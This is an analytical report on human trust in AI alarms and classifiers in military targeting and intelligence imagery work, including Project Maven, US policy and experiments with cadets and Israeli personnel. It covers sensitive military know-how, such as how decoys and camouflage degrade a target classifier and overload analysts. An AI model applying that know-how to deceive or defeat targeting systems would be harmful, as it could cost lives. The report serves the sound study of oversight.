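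Everyone practised on ten cases, then did 40 for a bonus, with feedback after each one.

| Help | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction and a statement that it is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| Prediction and its confidence score | 82.5% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without help, and the gain was less than two cases in 40. The helper was wrong in eight of the 40 cases. The researchers had chosen four of these so that the confidence score and the accuracy for similar people were both below 80%, which gave fair warning. Both figures were above 80% for the other four. This table shows how each display changed the odds that people followed the advice, compared with people who saw only the prediction.

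| | Right advice | Wrong advice, low figure | Wrong advice, high figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy only | 1.3 times | 1.4 times (may be chance) | 1.3 times (may be chance) |
| Confidence score | 2.1 times | 0.6 times | 2.8 times |
| Accuracy for similar people | 2.2 times | 0.6 times | 1.9 times |

Someone who would follow 75% of wrong advice shown without a confidence score would follow about 89% of it with a high score and about 65% with a low one. People followed the score whether or not the advice was right.

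These effects cancelled out for wrong advice overall, so neither display significantly changed how much of it people followed. The displays helped because people accepted more right advice. The cancelling out depends on the researchers' choice to make half the errors misleading. If a classifier gave high scores to most of its errors, the same display would lead people to accept more wrong advice. A unit should therefore find out what share of its classifier's errors have high scores before showing the scores.

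Behzad and colleagues suggest that showing accuracy for similar people calibrated trust slightly better than showing a confidence score, because fewer people followed wrong advice when it came with a high figure. But the difference was not statistically significant, and the confidence group scored higher on average. A more practical reason to show accuracy by group is that an analyst can remember that the classifier performs poorly in forests, and can still use that knowledge when a particular score is misleading.

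The method works only for weaknesses that somebody has found. Behzad and colleagues' second model predicted the helper's errors with only 66% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, even though the data set included 196,665 people. An imagery unit with a few hundred labelled launchers will probably be limited to broad categories such as terrain, season and camera angle.

### Explanations

An explanation shows which features of a case led to its score. One common method, LIME, fits a simple model that imitates the classifier on similar cases, then lists or highlights the features that mattered most. In a satellite picture, it might highlight a long cylinder on the back of a vehicle. In theory, an analyst who can see what the classifier responded to can spot its mistakes.

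Experiments give little support to this idea. In Zhang, Liao and Bellamy's experiment, explanations of single predictions had no noticeable effect on how well trust matched performance, according to Nizri and colleagues. Ahn and colleagues (2024) compared interpretability with information about accuracy. Behzad and colleagues report that both had modest effects on performance, and that only the information about accuracy clearly increased trust.

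More information about a model can do harm. Behzad and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Suresh, Lao and Liccardi as evidence that people with too much information follow both correct and incorrect advice more often. That fits *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, where explanations didn't help people override wrong advice. Chowdhury and Tanvir treat explanations as extra context rather than as a sign of how far to trust an alarm.

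An explanation may mislead analysts by making a false alarm convincing. For example, a missile launcher and a fuel tanker both have a long cylinder, so highlighting the cylinder as the reason for the alarm looks equally convincing on either. The highlight helps only when it exposes a mistake the analyst can recognise, such as when it falls on a shadow beside the vehicle. A unit can test its explanations by showing analysts a set of alarms already known to be true or false, with and without explanations. If the explanations lead analysts to accept more true alarms and just as many more false ones, they are making analysts more willing to accept alarms without helping them tell which are true.

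### Judging first, checking and handing over cases

A unit can also leave the display as it is and have analysts judge the picture before they see the alarm. *Modeling Responses to Alarm Systems* (2022) treated a decision as gathering evidence until there is enough for one answer, and found that people needed less evidence to agree with an alarm system than to disagree with it. This is partly sensible, since an alarm is itself evidence. But an analyst who sees the red box first can't easily tell how much of the final judgement came from the picture.

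Recording a judgement before seeing the box keeps the judgement independent of the box. This is awkward with alarms because the unit would have to mix in unflagged pictures, as in a blind second review. Adding one for every alarm at setting B would raise the daily work from about nine hours to 19. The extra work may be worthwhile for a sample of alarms, or for those that could lead to a strike. Everyone in Nizri and colleagues' experiment with loan officers judged first, so the experiment can't show whether doing so led to better decisions.

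Access to the original data has much better support. In Manzey's experiments, the cry-wolf effect almost disappeared once students could check alarms, and Wiczorek and Manzey's students made fewer wrong decisions with either type of alarm when they could check. But those students chose when to check. A forced check also catches errors in alarms that people would otherwise accept on sight, and it takes time even when the answer is obvious. If the check always gives the right answer and the analyst would otherwise accept the alarm, it is worth making when:

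(1 − PPV) × time lost by acting on a false alarm > time needed for the check

Suppose 88% of red boxes are true, a check takes two minutes, and a false report wastes an hour of somebody else's time. Accepting a box unchecked then wastes about seven minutes on average, so even these reliable alarms are worth checking. This assumes that analysts really look at the picture, but a rule that makes them open it can't prevent them from closing it without looking.

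Handing over only some cases reduces the number of decisions people make. The imagery classifier already does this crudely, because nobody looks at the tiles below its threshold. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) developed learning to defer, a method that trains a model to pass a case on when the person is likely to decide it better. Henrique and Santos note that the method assumes the person doesn't change. Analysts may change once the easy cases are gone, because they get less practice and see a different mix of pictures. They also never see the errors the classifier makes with confidence.

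A milder version leaves every decision to the person but shows advice only in some cases. Henrique and Santos report that Noti and Chen (2023) improved team performance this way, although the method requires access to the advice system. The Swedish breast-screening trial gives stronger evidence for dividing the work by score, though at least one radiologist still read every mammogram.

Henrique and Santos propose an indicator that marks each human or machine opinion as one to trust or distrust in a given case. It uses a contextual bandit, an algorithm that learns from past outcomes which choice works best in which circumstances. The algorithm takes in the facts of the case and all the opinions, estimates the best answer and marks the opinions that agree with it as ones to trust. On data from three earlier sets of experiments, following the indicator would have increased the teams' rewards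 by 10% to 38%.

Nobody in those experiments saw the indicator, so the gain is an estimate of what would have happened if people had obeyed it. The indicator is in effect another classifier, so an analyst would have to decide how far to trust it too. It also learns from outcomes, which an imagery unit often never finds out.

### Training on the system's actual errors

People can learn a PPV quickly if they find out when they are wrong, as the students in Wiczorek and Manzey's 2010 experiment did in 100 practice trials. But people who know the PPV can still make poor decisions. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk's students had both the practice and the true PPVs, and they lost two points for each wrong decision, whether they answered a false alarm or ignored a true one. With the plain alarm, ignoring all 68 alarms would have led to 29 mistakes, and answering all of them to 39. The students answered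 38, which would mean about 35 mistakes if they chose at random. Training should also teach people how to use the figures, for example to check every desert alarm first and then as many forest alarms as time allows.

None of these experiments compared trained people with untrained ones. In Behzad and colleagues' experiment, people who did well in practice also did well afterwards, but they may have been better at the task to begin with. The evidence that training improves trust is therefore weaker than the evidence that people learn from feedback.

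Rare targets also make practice on realistic samples almost useless. A random 100 tiles from the imagery example would probably contain no launcher. The unit has to collect the classifier's known errors, such as farm sheds in snow or launchers under nets, and mix them with cases the classifier gets right. Analysts can then judge each case and see the answer immediately. The collection should include missed launchers, because analysts will hardly ever see a miss at work.

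But such a collection gives analysts the wrong idea of how often errors occur. Somebody who has just seen 20 missed launchers in an hour may stop trusting the classifier whenever it raises no alarm. The instructor should give the real error rates for each kind of terrain and let the analysts practise on a stream of alarms with the usual PPV. Spreading the errors evenly through the session is also safer, since Behzad and colleagues list the order in which people meet an AI's errors among the influences on over-reliance. The unit needs a new collection after each update, or analysts will learn to expect mistakes that the classifier no longer makes.

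### Choosing a measure

The best-supported measure depends on which problem the unit has found. Most of the evidence comes from short experiments in which events were common, so a unit should try any of these measures on its own alarms first.

| Diagnosis | Best-supported measure | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Too many false alarms | A higher threshold, or several levels of alarm if somebody must check the lowest | Losing targets among the weakest alarms |
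| Over-acceptance | The system's accuracy in similar cases, with a required check where it is low | More acceptance of errors that come with a high figure |
| Blanket rejection | A separate level for alarms that are usually true, with their PPV | Accepting that level without looking |
| Poor discrimination between right and wrong alarms | A quick way to check the original data | Less time for other work |

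## How military and intelligence work differs from medicine and aviation

Most of the evidence so far comes from students, nurses and air traffic controllers. How well it applies to a targeting cell or an intelligence agency depends on the features in this table.

| | Hospital monitor | Air traffic conflict alert | Military targeting | Warning of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of alarms that are true or useful | 1% to 13% | About half | Varies widely, rarely public | Very low |
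| When people learn the truth | Minutes | Minutes | Days, or never | Months, or never |
| Opponent shapes the inputs | No | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| Time to decide | Minutes | Seconds to minutes | Seconds to days | Hours to months |
| Independent check | Look at the patient | Look at the radar | Original picture, other sensors | Other sources, often incomplete |
| Action can be undone | Usually | Usually | Not after a strike | Yes, at a cost |
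| Who pays for a false alarm | Staff and patient | Crew and controller | People at the site | Reservists and taxpayers |
| Who pays for a miss | Patient | People on board | Friendly troops | The whole country |

### Rarity, hurry and harm

The military base rate is unusual mainly because it can change so fast. Outside an epidemic, a hospital seldom sees a disease become 500 times as common within a week. Military targets are sometimes plentiful. In 2022, US Army staff helping Ukraine passed on 70 possible Russian targets on some days and 267 on their busiest, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of a book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. They had help from Maven, the Pentagon's main program for finding objects in imagery with AI. At setting B in the imagery example, a 500-fold rise in targets, from one tile in 10,000 to one in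 20, would raise the share of alarms that are true from 4% to about 95%. Even 4% is better than on a hospital ward where 1% of alarms need action.

Targeting staff are often in a hurry. Breaking Defense (2025) quotes Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), on an Army goal for units to make 1,000 decisions an hour on whether to choose or dismiss a target. If 20 people shared these decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision, less than the two-minute check in the imagery example. Intensive care staff are hurried too, and pilots have only seconds to obey a collision warning. But some intelligence work is slow. Pierson (2026), in *Sensing the Threat*, recalls that the photo interpreters who found Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962 gave the president thirteen days to act. The laboratory finding that busy people stop checking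 alarms therefore applies better to a targeting cell than to a team that studies a missile programme for months.

A nurse who doubts an alarm can look at the patient. An analyst who doubts a classifier's detection of a missile launcher can't visit the site, but can enlarge the picture or look for the vehicle on radar. A doctor can't check a sepsis alert as quickly, because no instant test confirms sepsis. However, a decoy with a metal frame may look like a real launcher in both the picture and the radar data, so radar doesn't always provide an independent check.

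Nobody can undo a strike or an unnecessary operation, but most alarms in imagery work lead only to a closer look. The same classifier may therefore need to meet different standards of accuracy, depending on what its alarms lead to.

The people who make the errors also bear less of the harm. A pilot who ignores a true warning may die with the passengers, but targeting staff are often far from the civilians killed by a false alarm and the soldiers killed by a missed launcher. The threshold rule requires a figure for each harm, so somebody has to decide how much weight to give harm to strangers. In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, a podcast interview, Manson says that people expect to tolerate more errors from algorithms in a Pacific war than on land, and certainly more than in a city. The argument is that civilian ships would have had time to leave, so most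 vessels still in the area would be hostile. This is sound under the threshold rule as long as the civilian ships really have left, but a fishing crew with a broken radio might still be there and be attacked by mistake.

### When nobody learns the answer

A nurse who answers an alarm usually sees within minutes whether the child is in trouble, but an analyst who reports a launcher may never find out whether it was one. Students in the laboratory could learn the PPV from 100 trials with feedback. An analyst at setting B gets about 93 alarms a day. If one alarm in 100 is eventually confirmed or ruled out reliably, collecting 100 such results takes about five months. By then the season, the software and the opponent's camouflage may all have changed, so the PPV the analyst has learned may no longer apply.

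A strike can also destroy the evidence of what the target was, and investigators may not settle the question. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven detected a vehicle near a US raid in Syria in 2019, and that the attack that followed killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm workers. The US military rejected the survivor's claim and never released the results of a second review. Anyone trying to learn from the detection would not know whether it was correct or a false alarm.

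Some questions have no PPV, even with perfect records. *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs* (2026), an essay that has not been peer reviewed, points out that many intelligence questions concern unprecedented events, or events so specific to one time and place that nothing comparable exists. An analyst can count how many of the last 100 boxes in forest were launchers, but would have much more trouble finding 100 cases like the possible collapse of a particular government.

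Feedback also has to reach the developers. Pierson, a former director for analysis at NGA, writes that secrecy rules routinely keep developers from the imagery they need to retrain their models. A classifier may therefore keep making an error for years after an analyst discovers it.

Feedback can also be poor in civilian work. Security analysts rarely learn that an alert they closed was a real attack, and a radiologist may learn of a missed cancer only years later. Intense fighting, meanwhile, can produce good feedback. Manson describes how Maven's early algorithms performed badly on snow and tanks in Ukraine, and how the Americans gathered new data and had companies retrain the algorithms overnight. Feedback is probably worst in peacetime surveillance, where nobody fires at the target or drives up to it. A unit doing that work will have to create its own feedback, for example by sending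 drones to a random sample of sites.

### An opponent who chooses the errors

In military and intelligence work, an opponent may deliberately try to mislead a classifier, which hospital patients don't usually do. The opponent can change both the classifier's sensitivity and its false-positive rate, so figures from last year's test may no longer apply.

One method is to cause false alarms. At setting B, the unit's 280 daily alarms include 80 real launchers. Suppose the opponent puts out 1,000 inflatable decoys, and the classifier flags 80% of them. The unit now gets 1,080 alarms a day, and the PPV falls from 29% to 7%. Checking them all would take 36 hours of work, but the three analysts have only 24 hours between them. If they check in random order, they reach about 53 of the 80 launchers. Sorting by score won't help much if the decoys score as high as real launchers. The analysts may also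 start to dismiss alarms without checking them.

The other method is to hide the launchers. If new netting halves the classifier's sensitivity, daily alarms fall from 280 to 240, just as they would if half the launchers had left the region. A commander can't distinguish successful camouflage from a withdrawal using the classifier's logs, and might badly want to believe in the withdrawal.

*The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes a training exercise in which an AI system watched a hotel's security cameras for a role-player. He left by a side exit with his head lowered and in a simple disguise, and the system ranked that camera below others with better matches. An analyst did not find him until another sensor suggested that he had left, and then recognised his uneven walk after rewinding the video. Talbert, an Army Reserve officer and data scientist, offers the story as an illustration,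 not as proof. He also cites public accounts of Chinese exercises in which decoy artillery drew strikes away from real weapons and the deceived side lost about half its forces, though he acknowledges that the details are limited.

Average accuracy is also a poorer guide to safety when an opponent is trying to deceive the classifier. *From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026) reports an argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention. Suppose one system is wrong in 20% of cases and its users catch half the errors, while another is wrong in 2% and its users catch one error in 20. Users end up wrong in 10% of cases with the first system and 1.9% with the second, so the more reliable system is safer on ordinary cases. But an opponent who learns what fools each system can produce such cases on purpose. If users still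 catch errors at the same rates, 95% of these deceptions succeed against the more reliable system and its users, compared with 50% for the other. A unit should therefore have a team try to fool the classifier and its users together, and report the result separately from average accuracy.

Deception also occurs in some civilian work. Airport screeners and network analysts have always faced it, and fake satellite-navigation signals near war zones have set off false terrain warnings in airliners.

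### Warnings of war

Intelligence agencies also watch for an attack on their own country, which may come once in a generation. The political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that failures to foresee such attacks are inevitable. He wrote that agencies often have some of the warning signs, but these are ambiguous and leaders misread or discount them. Making the warning system more sensitive lowers the risk of surprise, but it also produces more false alarms, which make leaders less responsive to warnings.

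Israel's experience in 1973 fits this argument, though not perfectly. In the spring, signs that Egypt was preparing to attack led the chief of staff, David Elazar, to raise readiness and call up some reservists at considerable expense. The head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, thought war unlikely, and no attack came. In the autumn, Egypt and Syria massed troops again, and Egypt presented its build-up as another exercise. Zeira again thought war unlikely, and Israel began a large call-up only on the morning of 6 October, hours before both countries attacked.

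The false alarm in spring was only one cause. Israeli intelligence also believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had weapons that could counter Israel's air force. And the spring may have taught leaders to trust the adviser who had dismissed the danger, since he had apparently been right, more than it taught them to distrust alarms. Accounts also differ on whether Egypt was bluffing in the spring or had planned an attack and postponed it. If Israel's preparations helped to cause a postponement, the alarm was correct and looked false because Israel had acted on it. A nurse who treats a child after an alarm can usually see that the child was ill, but a government that prevents an attack may have no evidence that one was coming.

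If leaders believe that one warning in ten is real, and hold this belief as firmly as if they had seen ten earlier warnings, five more false alarms should lower their estimate to about one in 15. Preparing for the next warning is still worthwhile if being caught unprepared is more than 14 times as bad as preparing for nothing, as it surely is for an invasion. This calculation assumes that the sixth warning is like the other five. An opponent can make that assumption false by holding exercises until the response weakens and then attacking.

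A better image classifier would solve only part of this problem. A program can count every tank near a border correctly and still be unable to distinguish an exercise from an invasion. Its alarms would be accurate, but most would not justify mobilisation.

### How Maven shows a detection

Project Maven began in 2017 as an attempt to find objects in drone video. Most of its users now work with the Maven Smart System, a platform built mainly by Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes the platform using public demonstrations, reporting and company documents. Computer-vision models search satellite and drone imagery and put a yellow box around each possible target, and human analysts are responsible for validating the labels. A single map combines the detections with other information, such as radar and intercepted signals.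 The version at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024. A user can select a detection, compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the strike and watch the result without leaving the program.

Giving users a quick way to check a detection is the measure with the best experimental support. Putting the sources together does this, but it helps only if users have time to check. In MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* (2025), Whitworth says that NGA receives "millions" of detections a day. At two minutes each, checking one million would keep about 4,200 people busy for an eight-hour shift. Kraus quotes an officer who described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." GZERO Media (2026) adds that the targeter was sceptical at first and could see little of why the machine had flagged each target. This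 sounds like automation bias, but neither account gives the share of accepted detections that were wrong, so it could also be reasonable trust in a system that had become good.

The most quoted accuracy figures are that Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. They come from a 2024 Bloomberg report. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* summarises that report and adds that Maven did worse outside deserts because its training data came mostly from deserts. The figures don't include false alarms. If 60% is the sensitivity and one tile in 1,000 shows a target, the PPV would be 38% with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, but 3% with a rate of 2%.

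The comparison also leaves out how many images analysts and the program can each examine. CSIS cites a 2022 estimate that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day's imagery from a single company's satellites. If analysts can examine only a tenth of the images, chosen at random, they find about 8% of the targets, while a program that examines every image finds 60%.

Earlier figures appear to conflict. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a report that the first algorithm was about 80% accurate a week after combat trials began. Kraus, summarising Manson's account of early use in Somalia, writes that more than half the detections were wrong. Both could be true if the 80% figure refers to sensitivity.

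The 60% figure still seems to be the latest public test result. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* claims "high accuracy", and Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war with Iran. The models have probably improved since 2024, but outsiders can't tell by how much.

The evidence on speed is better. CSIS cites an assessment that about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. CSIS also concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without lowering the quality of judgement, but gives no error rates to support this.

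### What never reaches the screen

Talbert's main argument is about targets that the system removes before a commander sees them. In ordinary automation bias, a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the system recommends. In what Talbert calls the triage trap, the commander sees one target and can only approve or reject it. Warning commanders not to trust the system too much won't help, because they see no other targets to consider.

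He therefore wants military doctrine to state when a system must show competing explanations, alternative targets or its own uncertainty, even if this takes longer. He also proposes that one person find a target and another approve it, that the system hide its confidence score until the analyst has recorded a judgement, and that whoever authorises a strike first explain it in one sentence. He would relax such rules for missile defence, where seconds matter.

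The triage trap partly overlaps with reliance on silence, which alarm researchers have studied for decades. Talbert adds that a ranking can hide a target even after the classifier has detected it, if nobody scrolls down that far. His only evidence that this is common is one exercise and press reports, which is thin. Filtering also has to be compared with what people would see without it. At setting B, the classifier hides 20 of 100 launchers. Three analysts looking at random tiles for a combined 24 hours would cover 720 of the 100,000 tiles and miss about 99 launchers. But the classifier's 20 misses may all be launchers under the same new netting, and an opponent can increase the number of misses once the netting works.

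Pierson, by contrast, would make machine detection the default for imagery and require a justification for manual scanning. She complains that American analysts still scan imagery and validate conclusions by hand, partly because they are personally accountable for errors. Her model is radiology, where machines make the first pass and doctors remain responsible for the diagnosis.

The best evidence from radiology doesn't fully support limiting human review to images that software flags. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, a radiologist still read every mammogram, and later symptoms revealed many of the missed cancers. Tumours also don't change their appearance to fool software, as a military adversary might. Machine-first detection may still be the only practical way to search so much imagery, but it would be easier to defend if people also examined some unflagged images, preferably where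 other intelligence suggests that something is hidden.

### Plans and predictions

Maven now includes large language models. CSIS says they find patterns across thousands of detections and help analysts interpret an enemy's intent and develop courses of action. Pfaff, of the US Army War College, argues that reliability is too narrow a test for such output. It suits a classifier that identifies enemy vehicles, because someone can in principle check the vehicle and retrain the model. A plan is harder to judge by its result, because a failed plan may have been the best one available and a successful one may have rested on a false pattern.

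Pfaff would instead ask whether people and machines together "fit" their environment. He divides fit into how well they represent the situation, how plausible their explanations are, and how well they revise both after feedback. Commanders would assess all three repeatedly during an operation.

He is right that one outcome is little evidence of a plan's quality, since nobody sees how the alternatives would have turned out. The argument is weaker for predictions. If a model makes 200 forecasts like "a 70% chance that the brigade will move by Friday", a unit can test its calibration by checking whether about 70% of them came true. Fit also lacks a measure or a passing score, and its third part needs the same feedback that much intelligence work lacks. For now, users should at least know which part of the screen comes from a classifier with a testable error rate and which comes from a language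 model's account of the enemy's intentions.

### What US policy requires

US policy requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, describes the wording as a deliberate choice that covers many kinds of system and leaves people responsible for all of them. Manson calls it vague and says it implies supervision more than human decision-making.

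Kahn argues that putting a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security, and that human control can make things worse. Navy pilots keep their hands off the control stick while a catapult launches their F/A-18, because the computer does better without them. The example is fair, but a catapult launch is much the same each time and no enemy is trying to change it, so it offers little guidance on when to let a classifier assess camouflaged targets without human control.

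The policy's wording comes from Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons. The directive's 2023 version also requires realistic testing, including against opponents who adapt and take countermeasures, and requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before they are developed and again before they are used. These are sensible requirements for dealing with deception, but the directive covers weapon systems, and software that suggests targets for people to approve may fall outside it. Kraus reports that Chris Donahue, the general who expanded Maven's use for Ukraine, agreed with Manson that Maven was a weapons system, though his opinion doesn't settle the legal question.

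Rules also need people to apply them. According to an article on SoylentNews, which republishes news from elsewhere, the Brennan Center for Justice found that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth halved the staff of the Pentagon's office for operational testing. The 2026 defence authorisation act, according to the same article, treats approval of targets and launches as "inherently governmental". That would keep contractors from making the decision, but it wouldn't require officials to spend longer looking at the picture.

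Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Directive 3000.09 sets no minimum time for a decision and doesn't require the approving officer to catch any particular share of false detections. An officer who accepts every detection may therefore satisfy the policy as fully as one who catches the false ones.

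## Experiments with soldiers, cadets and officers

Until recently, researchers had run few experiments on military personnel to test whether officers approve whatever a machine suggests. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, describes research on Australian and Korean soldiers' attitudes to AI as "more descriptive than experimental". Newer studies have given machine advice to West Point cadets, Israeli military personnel and Australian trainee officers, and none found much automation bias.

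### Aids that tell friend from foe

Older experiments on military tasks often used students instead of soldiers. In a series published in 2002, Dzindolet and colleagues had students look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of terrain, with help from an automated aid. Most students preferred to rely on their own answers, even after learning that the aid had made far fewer errors than they had.

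Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, simulated a device that sends a signal to a possible target. If the target is a friendly soldier with a working transponder, the transponder replies. Otherwise the device shows "unknown", and the target may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend with broken equipment. Half of the 24 participants were told how reliable the device was, and they adjusted their threshold for firing more appropriately than the others. Stating a device's reliability can help people decide how much evidence to require, though Dzindolet's students show that it may not overcome a preference for one's own judgement.

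### Cadets and civilians identify aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports a much larger experiment, in which 9,000 adults in nine countries had to decide whether pictures showed friendly or enemy aircraft. People with the least AI background were slightly averse to machine advice. Automation bias was highest among those with a little more background and levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this curve to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their own competence. The experiment provides little evidence about real experts, because only 25 participants answered both of its questions about AI correctly.

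Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026) gave the same test to 236 West Point cadets in 2025. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier experiment who had been to university and were 25 or younger.

Participants learned to recognise the aircraft by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. They practised on five pictures without a time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. Then they judged ten more, five easier and five harder, with seven or ten seconds for each. After most of their first answers, they saw a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still undergoing testing.

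| Easier pictures with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| "Rejected" right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias but just as averse to algorithms. Their evidence supports the first conclusion much better than the second because of the study's counting method.

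The table's percentages are shares of all trials with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. Each cadet judged five easier pictures, and four of the nine equally likely versions of a trial had AI advice, so 236 cadets should have produced about 524 such trials, close to the actual 516. The same calculation for the public gives 1,560, close to the actual 1,592. The AI was wrong in about half of these trials. In the study's regression, which covers only trials with wrong advice, the estimated chance of following that advice is 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. The cadets still did better, but both groups followed wrong advice about twice as often as the table suggests.

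The figures for rejecting correct advice are harder to use, because the study counts people as following advice only if they switched to it. Someone whose first answer was already correct had no reason to switch, and so appears to be counted as rejecting advice they agreed with.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the AI was right in half of the cadets' trials, or 258, and the cadets' first answers were right as often as in practice. The cadet and the AI would then have agreed from the start in about 199 of these trials. That leaves only about 30 of the 229 "rejections" in which a cadet kept a wrong answer despite correct advice. Under the same assumptions, about 304 of the public's 718 rejections would be real. Cadets would then have rejected about half of the correct advice that contradicted them, and the public about 80%.

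These estimates are sensitive to small changes in the inputs. If the cadets got right advice in 270 trials instead of 258, their share would fall to about a third. First answers may also have been less accurate under time pressure than in practice. The calculation can't establish how averse either group was, but it suggests that most of the published "aversion" was agreement. It also undermines the study's finding that people rejected right advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. Schemmer's two ratios would have avoided the problem.

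### What made the cadets more cautious

The cadets may have resisted wrong advice partly because they were better at recognising aircraft. The public scored 52% in practice, hardly better than guessing between the two possible answers. A person who is guessing has good reason to accept advice from a source that sounds competent, so some of the public's automation bias may have been sensible.

The regression adjusts for practice scores, and the difference between the groups remains. But five pictures are too few to measure skill well. Someone who is right 77% of the time on average will get three or fewer out of five about a third of the time. The adjustment therefore probably removes only part of the effect of skill.

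The groups also took the test three years apart, the public in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that the comparison is fair because the aircraft task doesn't depend on knowledge of technology, and because the average person still knows little about AI. These reasons do more to show that the task was comparable than that the people were. By 2025 many students had seen a chatbot confidently give a wrong answer, which few would have seen in 2022. The cadets were also all at an American academy and 72% were men, while the public sample came from nine countries and was 43% men. Of the cadets invited, 45% chose to take part, in return for a tiny amount of course credit.

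Greater knowledge of AI is another possible explanation, since cadets scored nearly twice as high on the knowledge questions. But in the regression, AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice, so the study gives little direct evidence that the cadets' knowledge protected them. This result need not contradict the curve that Horowitz and Kahn found, because the regression tested for a straight-line relation and could miss a curved one.

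Trust scores also did not predict who followed wrong advice. The cadets and the public behaved differently, although their average trust in AI was almost the same, at 0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two groups differed much more on individual questions. The public tended to agree that AI is more accurate than humans, while cadets tended slightly to disagree. Cadets were more likely than the public to find AI exciting, and also more likely to consider it dangerous.

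Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one described as still in testing. The description made virtually no difference among the public. Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' behaviour as well-calibrated trust, and it is sensible to give more weight to a tested system. But the researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, regardless of the description, so both kinds of adviser were right about half the time. The cadets had no way of knowing this. A vendor that exaggerates its testing could mislead officers who respond in the same way.

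Cadets also responded to AI and human advisers in much the same way, so their caution may have little to do with machines. They may just have been more confident in their first answers.

The experiment does not fully support the headline of Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026). The researchers did not train anyone to use AI advice, and they did not compare cadets before and after any course. They acknowledge they cannot prove that military training caused the difference. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

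### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky rebuilt the interface of an AI system used in military targeting for their study *Black Box Warfare*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026. They ran two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel decided whether to approve simulated strikes. The information came sometimes from the AI system and sometimes from human intelligence officers.

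Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from people rather than AI, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, writes that more detailed information eliminated the gap and that the team found no evidence of automation bias. He warns that this is a single study with clear limitations. The study's abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), claims only that explanatory features reduced the aversion to AI.

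The preference for human intelligence, which the researchers call algorithm aversion, may have been reasonable. Suppose an officer is 95% sure that a target is genuine when human intelligence identifies it and 85% sure when the AI does. If few civilians are at risk, the officer might require 80% certainty and approve both strikes. Near an apartment block, the officer might require 90% and approve only the strike based on human intelligence. Under the threshold rule, an officer who considers the AI slightly less reliable should prefer human intelligence most strongly where a mistake would do the most harm, which is what the experiments found. We would need to know how reliable the two sources really were to call that preference an error.

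A preference for human intelligence also doesn't rule out automation bias, because people can have that preference and still accept too much from both sources. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, a project description written before the results, presents the key question as whether officers would defer more to AI or rely more on human assessments. Officers who approved 80% of strikes suggested by people and 70% of those suggested by a machine would show an aversion to the machine. But if they approved the machine's suggestions equally often whether right or wrong, they would still approve 70% of the wrong ones.

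The effect of extra detail is encouraging but ambiguous. According to a reader's comment on Schneier on Security, each strike in the second experiment came with three items of source data. The abstract describes the evaluations as more thoughtful. Officers may have used the data to check each recommendation quickly, or the data may only have made the AI look more thorough. Only a test that included mistaken strikes could distinguish between these explanations.

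Approval was also higher among men, political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary, according to the same reader. A unit that examined only how officers respond to the machine could miss large differences between the officers.

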